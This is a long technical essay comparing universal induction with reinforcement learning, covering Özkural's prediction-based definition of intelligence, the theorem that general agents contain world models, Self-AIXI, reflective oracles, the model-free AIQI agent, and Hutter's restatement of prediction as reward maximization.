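Solomonoff proves a guarantee similar to the one for sequences. If the shortest description of the true source of the answers is k bits long, the expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every answer, is less than k · ln(2). For a 400-bit source, the limit is about 277, no matter how many questions people ask. He says a system that has mastered algebra will make mistakes if it suddenly receives questions about linguistics. The theorem allows for these mistakes because a source that answers questions on both subjects has a longer description, and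 therefore a higher limit, than one that answers only algebra questions.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, calls operator induction "AI-complete", meaning as hard as the problem of human-level AI. He imagines training a system on the solution to every mathematics and physics problem in the literature and then asking it for a theory that unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity. Solomonoff's theorem gives little assurance that this theory would be right, because it limits only the total error over a long series of answers. The answer to one question unlike any before it could be completely wrong without bringing the total near that limit.

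### Intelligence without reward

In 2017, Özkural defined intelligence as the capability of a mechanism to solve prediction problems. His measure has the same form as Legg and Hutter's:

Υ_O(π) = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · Ψ(μ, π) over all possible sources μ

Here π is a physical machine, μ is a source of questions and answers, and goodness of fit replaces expected reward. Simpler sources still get more weight. Özkural changes the Legg–Hutter measure because it seems to leave out systems that are not agents, and because he wants a physical theory of intelligence and utility has no physical unit.

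This measure gives a more sensible result for the machine that can explain how to get out of any maze but never makes a move. The machine scores high from the start because of what it knows, and adding a loop that carries out its advice does not raise the score. If we think the machine was already intelligent, this is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's definition.

However, the measure still depends on the choice of reference machine. Özkural proposes using the laws of physics as that machine, which would at least remove the choice. But he would still need to explain why sources that physics can produce simply should count for more.

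A smaller problem is that Ψ falls as data accumulate, because every new answer multiplies the scores by a number no greater than one. In the mushroom example, Ψ drops from 0.0023 to 0.0007 while the predictions improve. Comparing two machines by Ψ therefore requires giving both the same number of examples from each source, a number the formula does not specify.

The definition also covers less than Özkural suggests, unless we stretch the word "prediction". He says it covers search and planning algorithms, but a route planner works out the shortest way across a city from a map it already has. Calling the route an answer, and therefore a prediction, makes "prediction" meaningless, much as calling a clock an agent makes "agent" meaningless.

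### Agents as a product

The induction-first view is compatible with building agents. In *Omega*, Özkural (2018) proposes a refinement of Alpha built around a general induction program, the AI kernel. A user uploads data and selects a task, or defines a new one with a criterion of success. The system then runs many problem-solving methods in parallel and gives more time to those it predicts will succeed. It stores what worked and tries to improve its methods before the next task.

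Özkural writes that a general AI system must support robotics but "should not be limited to agent architectures", and that it should also handle databases, web search and data analysis. In a short subsection on agents, he says that basic goal-following and utility-maximizing agents can work much like a program that forecasts a time series. Each would have a learned model of the world and a planner.

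Omega is a plan for a system, and Özkural acknowledges that he assumes a working kernel without explaining much about how it works. The plan is still useful for showing that this view rejects agency as the foundation of AI. Özkural does concede a role for agents, saying that the system can deal with unknown environments by providing an agent architecture that explores "much as an animal does". He does not say that the kernel would explore on its own.

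### The argument that agents are a distraction

Özkural's papers supply the material for an argument that work on agents distracts from the main problem of AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents need prediction, because they cannot choose well among actions without some idea of what the actions lead to.
2. Many useful systems predict without pursuing goals.
3. What has to be added to a predictor to make an agent is simple. Özkural bases this on his proposition that RL reduces to operator induction.
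4. Research effort therefore belongs to induction.

Arthur Franz, an independent researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning*. Franz argues that research on general AI should focus mainly on compressing all sequences up to some level of complexity.

Few people would dispute that agents need prediction, but this makes induction the more basic problem only if prediction is not itself a special case of RL. The premise about useful systems is clearly true of narrow tools, such as a program that classifies medical images. The argument works only if the premise is also true of general systems, which depends on whether a generally intelligent system has to be an agent.

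The argument depends most on the premise that turning a predictor into an agent takes only a simple addition. We can test this by asking whether an ideal reinforcement learner loses anything when rewritten as a predictor, what a learner loses when it cannot choose its own data, and whether choosing an action is just one more prediction. Engineers first train language models to predict text and then often apply RL, so we can also test the premise in practice by looking at what the RL adds.

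Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a researcher's next year of work would achieve more on induction than on agents. A task can be simple to describe but hard to do well. For example, the part of AIXI's formula that chooses actions takes up half a line, but nobody could compute it for a long future.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives some support to the complaint about research effort. It claims that research on language-model agents has focused almost exclusively on policies and neglected models that predict how the environment will respond. Its remedy is to train such a model and use it to build better agents. This supports doing more work on prediction, but it isn't a reason to reduce work on agents.

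### General agents contain world models

The best evidence that agents need prediction comes from a Google DeepMind group that includes David Abel, who is in the agent-first camp. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

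Their proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability p, and we offer the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press button A first, and then the door must open on at most k of the next 100 pulls, or it can press button B first, and then the door must open on more than k. A competent agent picks the more likely alternative. If we vary k and the agent switches from B to A at around k = 70, p must be about 0.7. We learn this without looking inside the agent, and it could not have chosen so well unless its policy contained the information.

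The theorem limits the error of the estimate:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not have a world model, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely the action is to work.

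The result depends on several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state in full, and the probabilities never change. The agent can reach any state from any other, and it always makes the same choice in the same situation. It must also stay within the failure-rate limit for every goal in the relevant set.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about failure rates, but the average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and cannot see everything. For agents that randomize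 in a fully visible environment, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

This strongly supports the premise that agents need prediction, at least in environments of this kind, but it does not show that prediction is enough. Richens and colleagues point out that a good world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience, but someone or something still has to do the planning. They also say that training an agent to generalize across many tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder. Their theorem also concerns predictions about the effects of actions, which may not be learnable from observation alone.

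The theorem even gives a reason to doubt that agents are a distraction. If an agent must learn how its world works to master many multi-step goals, then training agents on such goals is one way to make a machine do induction. Richens and colleagues see the result as a reason to build world models explicitly, which is closer to Özkural's position, but the theorem is compatible with either strategy.

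### Which questions deserve an answer?

A measure of prediction does not show which questions are worth answering. In the version of operator induction that Özkural uses, the system looks for regularities that link questions to answers and ignores those among the questions. His measure weights each source by its simplicity. A machine could score well by predicting thousands of simple, useless patterns without predicting anything that would help cure a disease.

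Özkural could reply that Legg and Hutter's agent does not decide what is worth achieving either, because the environment supplies the reward. In both theories, the standard of importance comes from outside the system. This may be an advantage for a scientist's assistant, since the scientist decides what to ask. The system can also help with that decision by learning to answer questions such as "Which experiment would tell us most about this disease?"

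The reply is weaker when time and memory are limited. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program, so it never has to choose what to learn about, but a real machine does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 paper, notes that models may represent different parts of the world, in more or less detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. To make that choice, a machine needs some idea of what its predictions are for.

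In Alpha, a person does much of that choosing. Solomonoff called the training sequence perhaps the most critical component of the system. Each problem has to be hard enough to make the machine develop a new concept but easy enough for it to solve. He warned that for some versions of the system, designing the sequence could become as difficult as teaching people.

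## Can an ideal reinforcement learner be rewritten as a predictor?

Özkural claims that a predictor needs only a simple addition to become an agent. He bases this on Proposition 1 of his 2017 paper, which reduces RL to operator induction. He offers the proposition while defending operator induction against two objections. The first is that a changing environment calls for an active agent, and he replies that we can treat each decision as a separate induction problem. The second is that basic Solomonoff induction predicts only the next bit, whereas an agent needs to know how much total reward to expect. Proposition 1 describes how a predictor could learn that total directly.

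### From a history to questions and answers

Suppose a learner has taken n actions and received n rewards. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Choose a start time i and an end time j, with 1 < i ≤ j ≤ n.
2. Form a question from everything that happened before step i, the action at step i, and the numbers i and j. The answer is the total reward rᵢ + … + rⱼ.
3. Do this for every possible pair of times, and solve operator induction for the resulting questions and answers. The solution gives a probability for each possible total.
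4. At the next decision, ask about each available action in turn, using the whole history as the past and the planning horizon as the end time. Take the action with the highest predicted total.

Özkural writes each step as an observation, a reward and an action, in that order. Taken literally, this means the action of step i comes after the reward of step i and so can't affect it. The construction makes sense if we number the steps so that the action comes first and rᵢ is the reward that follows it.

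The phone caller on the hillside gives a small example. Over four minutes, the caller waits at the foot of the hill and gets one bar, climbs and gets none, then waits at the top for two minutes and gets four bars each time. This history yields six pairs:

| Rewards before the action | Action | Minutes added up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climb | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Climb | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Climb | 2 to 4 | 8 |
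| 1, 0 | Wait | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | Wait | 3 to 4 | 8 |
| 1, 0, 4 | Wait | 4 | 4 |

A history of n steps yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for n = 4 and 499,500 for n = 1,000. Özkural acknowledges this quadratic growth. The questions also repeat the history, so writing them all out for n = 1,000 would mean listing about 167 million past steps. A computer can easily avoid this repetition by storing the history once and referring back to it.

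A more serious problem is that the answers overlap. Operator induction multiplies the probabilities of all the answers as if each were new evidence. But the 499,500 answers come from only 999 rewards, and the reward at step 500 is part of 249,999 answers. A single lucky reward at that step could therefore affect the scores about as much as a quarter of a million separate observations. We can fix this by using only pairs whose stretches of time do not overlap.

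### The missing later actions

The other flaw is harder to repair. Each question specifies the learner's next action but not the later ones, and the total reward depends on those too.

A learner plays a short game many times. Move R gives a reward of 6 and ends the game. Move L gives no immediate reward and leads to a choice between "up", which gives 10, and "down", which gives 0. The learner plays its first 200 games at random, so it tries L about 100 times and receives 10 in half of those games and 0 in the other half. It therefore predicts a reward of 5 for L and 6 for R, and plays R. Because it no longer plays L, its records on L never change, and it keeps playing R even though L followed by "up" would give 10.

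The predictor has described the data correctly. It has learned that "up" gives a reward of 10 and "down" gives 0, because some of the questions are about that choice. The learner would go up if we put it there. But the predictor's estimate for L describes the random player that produced the records, and the learner no longer plays like that. AIXI maximizes over later actions as well as the next one, so it would use the same facts to value L at 10 and play it immediately.

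A little randomness also solves the problem, though more slowly. Suppose the learner makes one move in ten at random. It then plays L in about one game in twenty and, once there, goes up 95 percent of the time, so the average reward in these new games is 9.5. If the predictor averages the rewards from all the games in which the learner played L, its estimate passes 6 after 29 new ones, or roughly 580 games in all. The learner then switches to L, and the estimate keeps rising towards 9.5.

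Özkural could instead put all the later actions into the question, which would make the prediction problems well defined. "L then up" and "L then down" would be separate questions, with answers 10 and 0, and the learner would choose correctly at once. But much of the work would then be searching for a plan. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences to compare. If the environment is partly random, searching for a fixed sequence is the wrong approach, because the best later action depends on what the learner observes along the way.

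Özkural also refers to OOPS-RL, a design that includes such a search. One module looks for the best model of the world, and another looks for the best control program to use with it. OOPS-RL would handle the game correctly if both searches succeeded, and Özkural points out that a modified version of Levin's search could do both. This is a reasonable way to build an agent, but it weakens his conclusion that all the intelligence comes from induction. He bases that conclusion on the remark that adding up rewards and taking a maximum surely contribute none, but searching through control programs involves much more than taking a maximum.

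### Predicting one's own actions

Another approach keeps the single maximization and uses the predictor to predict the learner's own later actions. Hutter suggested a version of this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treating the agent's actions as random variables to predict along with everything else. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into an agent called Self-AIXI.

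Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is a weighted set of possible environments, as in AIXI. The other is a weighted set of policies that the agent might itself be following, and the agent updates those weights by observing its own actions. The value of an action a is then

Q(a) = sum of ω(π) · w(ν) · Q(a; π, ν) over all policies π and environments ν

where ω(π) and w(ν) are the current weights, and Q(a; π, ν) is the return expected if the agent takes action a in environment ν and then follows policy π. The agent takes the action with the highest value. It does not optimize any later action, because it predicts what it will do.

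This lets the agent improve, because the best next action is always at least as good as the one it would have predicted itself taking. The agent takes that action, the policy mixture learns from it, and later predictions assume slightly better behaviour. Catt and colleagues were partly trying to explain why game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero work so well. These programs train a network to predict the moves that their own search selects, so the results of one search are available for the next. A pure planner discards that work and starts again after each observation.

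The paper also compares approximations of the two agents that replace the universal predictor with one that needs little compute. The Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and equally well in the other two.

Catt and colleagues present a proof that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the behaviour the agent predicts of itself must not fall much further short of the optimum after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall after avoided actions can be at most about 11 percent larger. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in some exotic cases.

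The game with L and R is fairly ordinary, and it can violate the assumption. Suppose the agent's model of itself gives even odds to "up" and "down". After R the agent loses nothing, while after L it expects 5 when 10 is available. It keeps playing R and never sees itself choose "up". The policy mixture might still come to predict "up" by generalizing from sensible choices the agent has made elsewhere, but this isn't guaranteed.

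In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is an agent that wants to get from one island to another and swims very well, but could also choose to sink once in the water. If it isn't sure it would choose to swim, it may never jump in and learn that it would. The assumption amounts to giving the agent that knowledge in advance. Wyeth tried to replace it with a more transparent condition, that the agent assigns a high enough probability to continuing to choose actions by its current rule. He later marked the resulting theorem as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

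*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) confirms the objection. It proves that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and predict their own behaviour after that, as Self-AIXI does, need not converge to agents that plan over the whole future. A pessimistic model of itself can trap such an agent. So Self-AIXI, as Catt and colleagues defined it, is not a general replacement for AIXI.

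An agent can also have good reasons to doubt its own later behaviour. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A planner like AIXI assumes that it will carry out its plans, so it keeps returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that its plans fail there and stay out. The same uncertainty keeps the swimmer on the island, and Wyeth suspects that the two effects can't be separated.

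### The grain of truth

Any predictor that has to predict itself faces another difficulty. A mixture is sure to learn the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses and has some weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth. For the passenger logging phone reception from the bus, this means that some program could generate the log. For an agent that predicts its own actions, one of the hypotheses must be the agent's own policy.

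Solomonoff's mixture does not satisfy this condition. It contains every computable policy, but an agent that uses the mixture to choose its actions has a policy that no program can compute. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI's actions as computable only in the limit. Adding such policies to the mixture would make it harder to compute, and the agent's policy could again fall outside it. Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to its policy class, and list this assumption among their work's limitations.

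The known solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs. A program can ask whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above p, even if that program consults the oracle too. An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same question would be wrong about some programs. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints 1, and if it always answers no, the program always prints 1, so either answer is false.

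The contradiction disappears if the oracle can answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. Programs with access to the oracle form a class that includes agents that predict members of the same class.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such an oracle to give Self-AIXI a policy class that contains its own policy. This provides the grain of truth but does not remove the trap in the game with L and R. They note that nobody has shown the off-policy assumption to hold for any particular pair of policy and environment classes.

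However, no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. The oracle shows that a universal self-predictor is a consistent idea, which was not obvious, but we cannot build one this way.

### AIQI

Self-AIXI still contains a model of the environment. Most practical RL programs are model-free, meaning they don't use one, and Özkural's proposal is also closer to this approach. For years it was an open problem whether a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents one that comes close to optimal, called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), where Q is the usual symbol for an action value.

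AIQI applies universal induction to returns. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. For each available action, it predicts the discounted return over the next H steps. The prediction is a probability for each of M possible levels of return.
2. It averages those levels, weighted by their probabilities, to get an estimated action value.
3. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks any of the actions at random, with equal chances.

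The agent records the result of each action and, once it knows a return, updates the weights of its return predictors by Bayes' theorem. It does not simulate the environment or compute a plan.

When the agent acts, it does not yet know its most recent returns. If H is 3, for example, the return from minute 8 includes the reward at minute 10, so the agent does not know that return when it chooses its action at minute 10. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only every N steps, where N is at least H, and use N predictors in rotation. If N is also 3, the agent predicts the return from minute 10 using the returns from minutes 1, 4 and 7. At minute 11, it uses the next predictor, with the returns from minutes 2, 5 and 8.

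This arrangement also avoids the overlap in Özkural's data. With N = 3 and a history of 1,000 steps, each predictor learns from about 333 returns, and no reward is counted in more than one of those returns. AIQI is otherwise quite close to Proposition 1. In both, the learner predicts total reward from the history and the next action, and picks the action with the highest prediction. AIQI's most important addition is a small probability τ of taking a random action.

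### What Kim and Lee prove

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is nearly optimal in the limit, provided that its predictors have a grain of truth. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they can set H, M, N and τ for any tolerance ε so that the agent's expected return eventually stays within ε of the best return any policy could get from the same history. This happens with probability one in every environment in the class. A reflective oracle again supplies the grain of truth, for environments that programs with access to the oracle can simulate.

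For a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, their conditions allow these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random action, τ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Levels of return, M | 1,000 |
| Steps in each return, H | 66 |
| Steps between inserted returns, N | 104 |

The proof starts from a theorem about Bayesian mixtures, which implies that if a mixture contains the truth, its predictions converge to the truth on the histories that actually occur. AIQI therefore learns the returns that its own behaviour produces. But to avoid getting stuck like the player who always chose R, it also needs accurate estimates for paths it rarely takes. Because it sometimes acts at random, every finite sequence of actions keeps some chance of happening, so the convergence extends to those paths too.

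The rest of the proof shows that small improvements add up to a good policy. If the estimates are accurate, the agent can gain very little by changing one action and then carrying on as before. Kim and Lee show that its current shortfall from the optimum is at most this one-step gain plus γ times its expected shortfall one step later, along the path where it has most to gain. They then apply the inequality repeatedly to the later shortfall. Each repetition multiplies that shortfall's contribution to the bound by γ, so it eventually becomes negligible. In the game with L and R, the agent first learns to go up when it happens to reach that choice. L then becomes the better move, and a single change of action is enough to reach the best policy.

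In one respect the result is stronger than any that could be proved for AIXI, because Tor Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, meets this standard for tolerances below one quarter. However, the standard compares the agent only with the best any policy could still do from its current history, so an agent that has wrecked itself while exploring counts as optimal. Catt and colleagues had avoided closely related standards for Self-AIXI, partly because agents that meet them are certain to die eventually.

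Kim and Lee use the same methods to prove that Self-AIXI, if it occasionally takes a random action, becomes nearly optimal without the "sensible off-policy" assumption, though it still needs the grain of truth. They also show that several AIQI agents playing one another settle into an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. This result requires each agent to have a grain of truth about the environment that the others create.

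Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can be near-optimal without an explicit world model. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models, because that theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, while AIQI pursues one reward signal. If we changed what counted as reward, AIQI's estimates would be out of date, and it would have to learn new ones from experience.

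### Learning from someone else's behaviour

AIQI's guarantee holds only when the agent learns from its own actions. AIXI also has a property called self-optimization. If some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment in the class from histories produced by another policy, then AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property.

Their counterexample resembles the game with L and R. An episode lasts H steps and gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step. If the agent starts with action 1 and later deviates, it gets nothing. If it starts with any other action, it gets a smaller reward, such as 0.3. After starting with action 1, the policy that produced the history completes the sequence only 15 percent of the time. Ignoring the discount, which affects both options equally, AIQI learns that action 1 is worth 0.15 and the alternatives 0.3. So it starts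 each episode with one of the alternatives, unless it is exploring.

Again the predictions are accurate for the policy that generated the data. AIXI could work out from the same records that taking action 1 every time yields 1, since it evaluates what it could do instead of what the earlier policy did. If AIQI then took control and kept learning from its own behaviour, the other theorem would apply and its estimates would eventually improve. But a predictor often has only records of other people's behaviour. Replacing planning with the prediction of returns then loses the ability to evaluate policies other than the one that produced the records, and more data of the same kind won't restore it.

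### Three small games

To test the idea on a computer, Kim and Lee replaced the universal predictor with context tree weighting, a fast method that mixes predictions based on different lengths of recent history. They compared this version of AIQI with an established approximation of AIXI that models the environment with the same kind of predictor and plans by sampling possible futures.

The programs played three games:

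- rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock
- Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards
- a search for a goal square on a 4 × 4 grid

Kim and Lee ran each experiment with eight random seeds. AIQI did better in all three games when given the same limited computing time. It decides much faster because it does not sample possible futures.

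This is encouraging for replacing planning with prediction, but it is a comparison of computing time. AIQI got up to 100,000 steps of experience in each game, while the AIXI program got only 10,000. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee also had the AIXI program sample fewer futures on the grid. They note that the AIXI program can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing. AIQI also explored much more than the theorem requires. It began by choosing almost every action at random, and its exploration rate never fell below 1 percent. The games are also tiny, so we can learn little from them about problems where a useful sequence of actions is hard to find by chance.

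### Which reduction has been shown?

This work supports the view that RL can be restated as prediction plus a maximum over actions, once we correct what the learner has to predict. Suppose a learner could predict, after every possible history, the return from taking each action and then behaving as it actually would. If it always took the action with the highest predicted return, changing a single action would not improve its return after any history. With discounted and bounded rewards, no combination of changes would improve it either, so the learner's policy would be optimal.

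Proposition 1 does not quite achieve this. Its training data contain the returns that followed earlier behaviour, so even a perfect predictor trained on them may not predict the returns of the agent's current behaviour. Self-AIXI estimates the right returns but can get stuck on a wrong estimate. AIQI avoids getting stuck by exploring, and its predictions become accurate as its behaviour settles.

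No one has shown that the reduction holds for the amount of data needed. Kim and Lee's theorem applies in the limit and does not bound how long the agent takes to get there. The proof suggests how slow learning might be in the worst case. It relies on a guaranteed minimum probability that the agent follows any particular sequence of 39 actions, and with the settings above and two actions, that minimum is less than one in 10¹²⁸. The agent may learn far faster in an ordinary environment, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Solomonoff's bound for passive prediction, by contrast, limits the total error.

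These results also don't show that the rewriting reduces computation in general. The general theorem uses a predictor that no program can run, and the experiments found reduced computation only in three small games.

AIQI nevertheless supports Özkural's view better than his own proposition does. It has no planner or explicit model of the world, and it learns only by induction on returns. However, its guarantee depends as much on its random choices as on its predictor, because without them a learner with the same predictor can play R for ever. Someone could still say that AIQI's intelligence comes from induction, on the grounds that random choices are not intelligent.

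## Is prediction itself a special case of reinforcement learning?

Kim and Lee built an agent out of a predictor, but Hutter had already done the reverse. To show how general AIXI is, he wrote four familiar kinds of problem as environments for it: predicting a sequence, playing a strategic game, minimizing a function and learning from examples. He describes the constructions in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and refers readers to a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and his 2005 book for the formal proofs. If the constructions work, prediction is a special case of RL, and anyone who calls RL a special case of prediction has to explain why that reduction matters more.

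### Predicting a sequence for reward

Take the bus passenger's log of phone reception. Hutter turns the prediction of such a log into an RL problem as follows:

1. The agent's action is a guess at the next bit, 0 or 1.
2. The environment returns a reward of 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. The environment returns no other observation. Anyone who knows these rules can work out the bit from the guess and the reward.

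Suppose first that the agent knows the true probabilities. Its guesses have no effect on later bits, so giving up reward now never earns it more later. If the next bit has a 0.7 probability of being 1, guessing 1 earns 0.7 on average and guessing 0 earns 0.3. Over m steps, the agent's expected reward is m minus its expected number of errors. The ideal agent therefore makes the same guesses as the ideal predictor.

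Learning an unknown source is harder for AIXI than for a Solomonoff predictor. Suppose a sequence has no randomness and its shortest program is 400 bits long. A Solomonoff predictor that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most about 400 errors, because each error eliminates at least half the remaining weight on its hypotheses. The best bound Hutter can prove for AIXI is on the order of 2⁴⁰⁰ errors. AIXI does not know at the start that it faces a prediction problem. Some of its hypotheses are environments that would have rewarded both guesses or neither, so getting no reward for guessing 1 does not establish that the right bit was 0. Each wrong guess is sure to eliminate only one of the programs of about 400 bits or fewer.

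Hutter suspects that the real figure is much closer to the predictor's, since he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI does much worse. He has not proved this, and even the weak limit covers only sequences without randomness and an agent that looks one step ahead. He has shown that a prediction problem can be written as an RL problem, but not that an RL agent can solve it with about as little data as a predictor.

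### Games, functions and routes

In Hutter's version of a strategic game, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward comes at the end. In function minimization, the action is an input to try, and the reward is the negative of the function's value, so lower values give a higher reward.

Hutter uses a small example to show why looking one step ahead is not enough for minimization. A function has two inputs, 0 and 1, and its value at each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries input 0 and gets 2. The expected value at input 1 is 2.5, so an agent that minimizes only the next trial's expected value repeats input 0 forever. But if at least four trials remain, testing input 1 gives a lower expected total. The agent can then keep using whichever input has the lower value, which averages 1.75, so four trials add up to 7.75 on average, compared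 with 8 for repeating input 0.

A sequence predictor never faces this choice, because it learns the next bit no matter what it guesses. Prediction is the part of RL where exploration and planning don't help.

Restating a problem can also make it look easier than it is. Given all the distances between cities, a version of AIXI immediately outputs the shortest route for a travelling salesman, but only because its formula contains a complete search of the routes. Hutter calls reducing such a problem to AIXI "overkill", since it replaces a hard problem with an uncomputable one.

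### The price in bits

A simpler way to turn supervised learning into RL is to define the reward from the loss, so that smaller losses give larger rewards. Barto and Dietterich describe this method but add that it is not clear why anyone would want to use it, because the resulting problem is harder.

Information theory shows how much more difficult it can be. Suppose a learner must name the correct one of 1,000 equally likely labels. A teacher who gives the answer conveys log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. A teacher who only says whether a guess was right conveys

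−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the probability that the guess is right. For a random guess p is 0.001, and the reward conveys about 0.011 bits.

| Equally likely labels | Bits in the correct label | Bits in a right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |

With two labels, the reward conveys as much information as the correct label, provided the learner knows how rewards are assigned. With 1,000 labels, it conveys less than 1/800 of the information in the correct label, although prediction can still be restated exactly as reinforcement learning. If the teacher keeps asking the same question, the learner needs about 500 guesses on average to find an answer that a single labelled example would supply.

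In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander imagines an environment that presents arithmetic questions in English and gives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At first the agent types random characters. In his illustration, millions of turns pass before it answers correctly by luck, and billions more pass while it works out what the environment rewards.

Learning from rewards instead of correct labels loses less information as the learner improves. If the learner gives one label a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, the correct label provides about 6 bits of information and the reward provides 1. Hutter's advice for teaching a game follows the same logic. He suggests that the teacher rate about the better half of the agent's moves as good, and raise the standard as the agent gains experience. The amount of information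 in the feedback also depends on the type of loss. If a learner guesses 10 for an unknown number and is told that its squared error is 9, the number must be 7 or 13.

The learner can also avoid most of the loss if the answers reach it as observations. In Hutter's construction for learning from examples, the agent sees pairs, such as an object and its colour, mixed with questions in which the second item is missing, and it earns a reward for each correct answer. Short programs that reproduce the examples have to encode the relation between the items, so the agent learns the relation without any reward. It only needs the rewards to learn to answer questions with that knowledge, which takes a small, fixed amount of information. If the agent sees only questions, it has to learn the whole relation from the rewards.

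Hutter offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof, but it changes how to interpret the comparison of bits. RL loses most of the signal if the labels have to pass through the reward, but can keep it if they arrive as observations. In that case, the agent learns the relation by ordinary induction, which AIXI can do because it contains a Solomonoff predictor.

### "Reward is enough"

Hutter's restatements reward the agent for correct guesses. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that one can induce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, such as one for each correctly identified object. Their bolder hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward in general, and that maximizing even a simple reward will require many of them if the environment is rich enough.

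One of their examples is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognize pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. They apply the same reasoning to abilities that researchers usually study as separate problems:

- **Perception.** Researchers often treat it as supervised learning from labelled examples. An agent that acts for reward also has to decide where to look and whether a look is worth the effort. The cost of mistaking a crocodile for something else depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming.
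- **Language.** Silver and colleagues grant that predicting text has been very successful. But people also use language to get things done, as when a salesperson learns to talk in ways that increase sales, and new situations may call for language that no existing collection of text contains.
- **Generalization.** An animal that eats fruit may encounter a new tree every day, and may also have to cope with injury or drought. It has to apply past experience to new conditions within a single life.

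Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one reward, whereas the reward hypothesis that Abel and colleagues question is about whether rewards can express every goal. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will develop general intelligence in practice. They give no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They do not specify the agent's design.

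Slides for a 2025 course at McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which is a fair description of the hypothesis. Collecting as many pebbles as possible would plausibly require an understanding of tides. But a reward of +1 per pebble provides very little information about tides, so the need for an ability does not explain how the agent acquires it. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which mastered openings, tactics and endgames in Go with no reward except the final result. A win or a loss provides at most one bit of information per game, but a program can play a great many games against itself, more easily than a pebble collector could repeat its experience in the world.

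Silver and colleagues answer this worry by saying that an agent can learn from more than its reward. For example, it can predict its observations and use the predictions to plan. That is a good answer, but it assigns much of the learning to prediction, and Özkural could accept it. However, Silver and colleagues argue that prediction alone is not enough for goal-directed intelligence, because it includes no principle for choosing actions.

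### The replies

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) criticizes Silver and colleagues for relying on a single-number reward and treating problems with several objectives as special cases. It proposes a reward with separate components. This difference matters more for which goals a reward can represent than for the claim about abilities, because a squirrel with separate rewards for food and safety would still need to see and remember.

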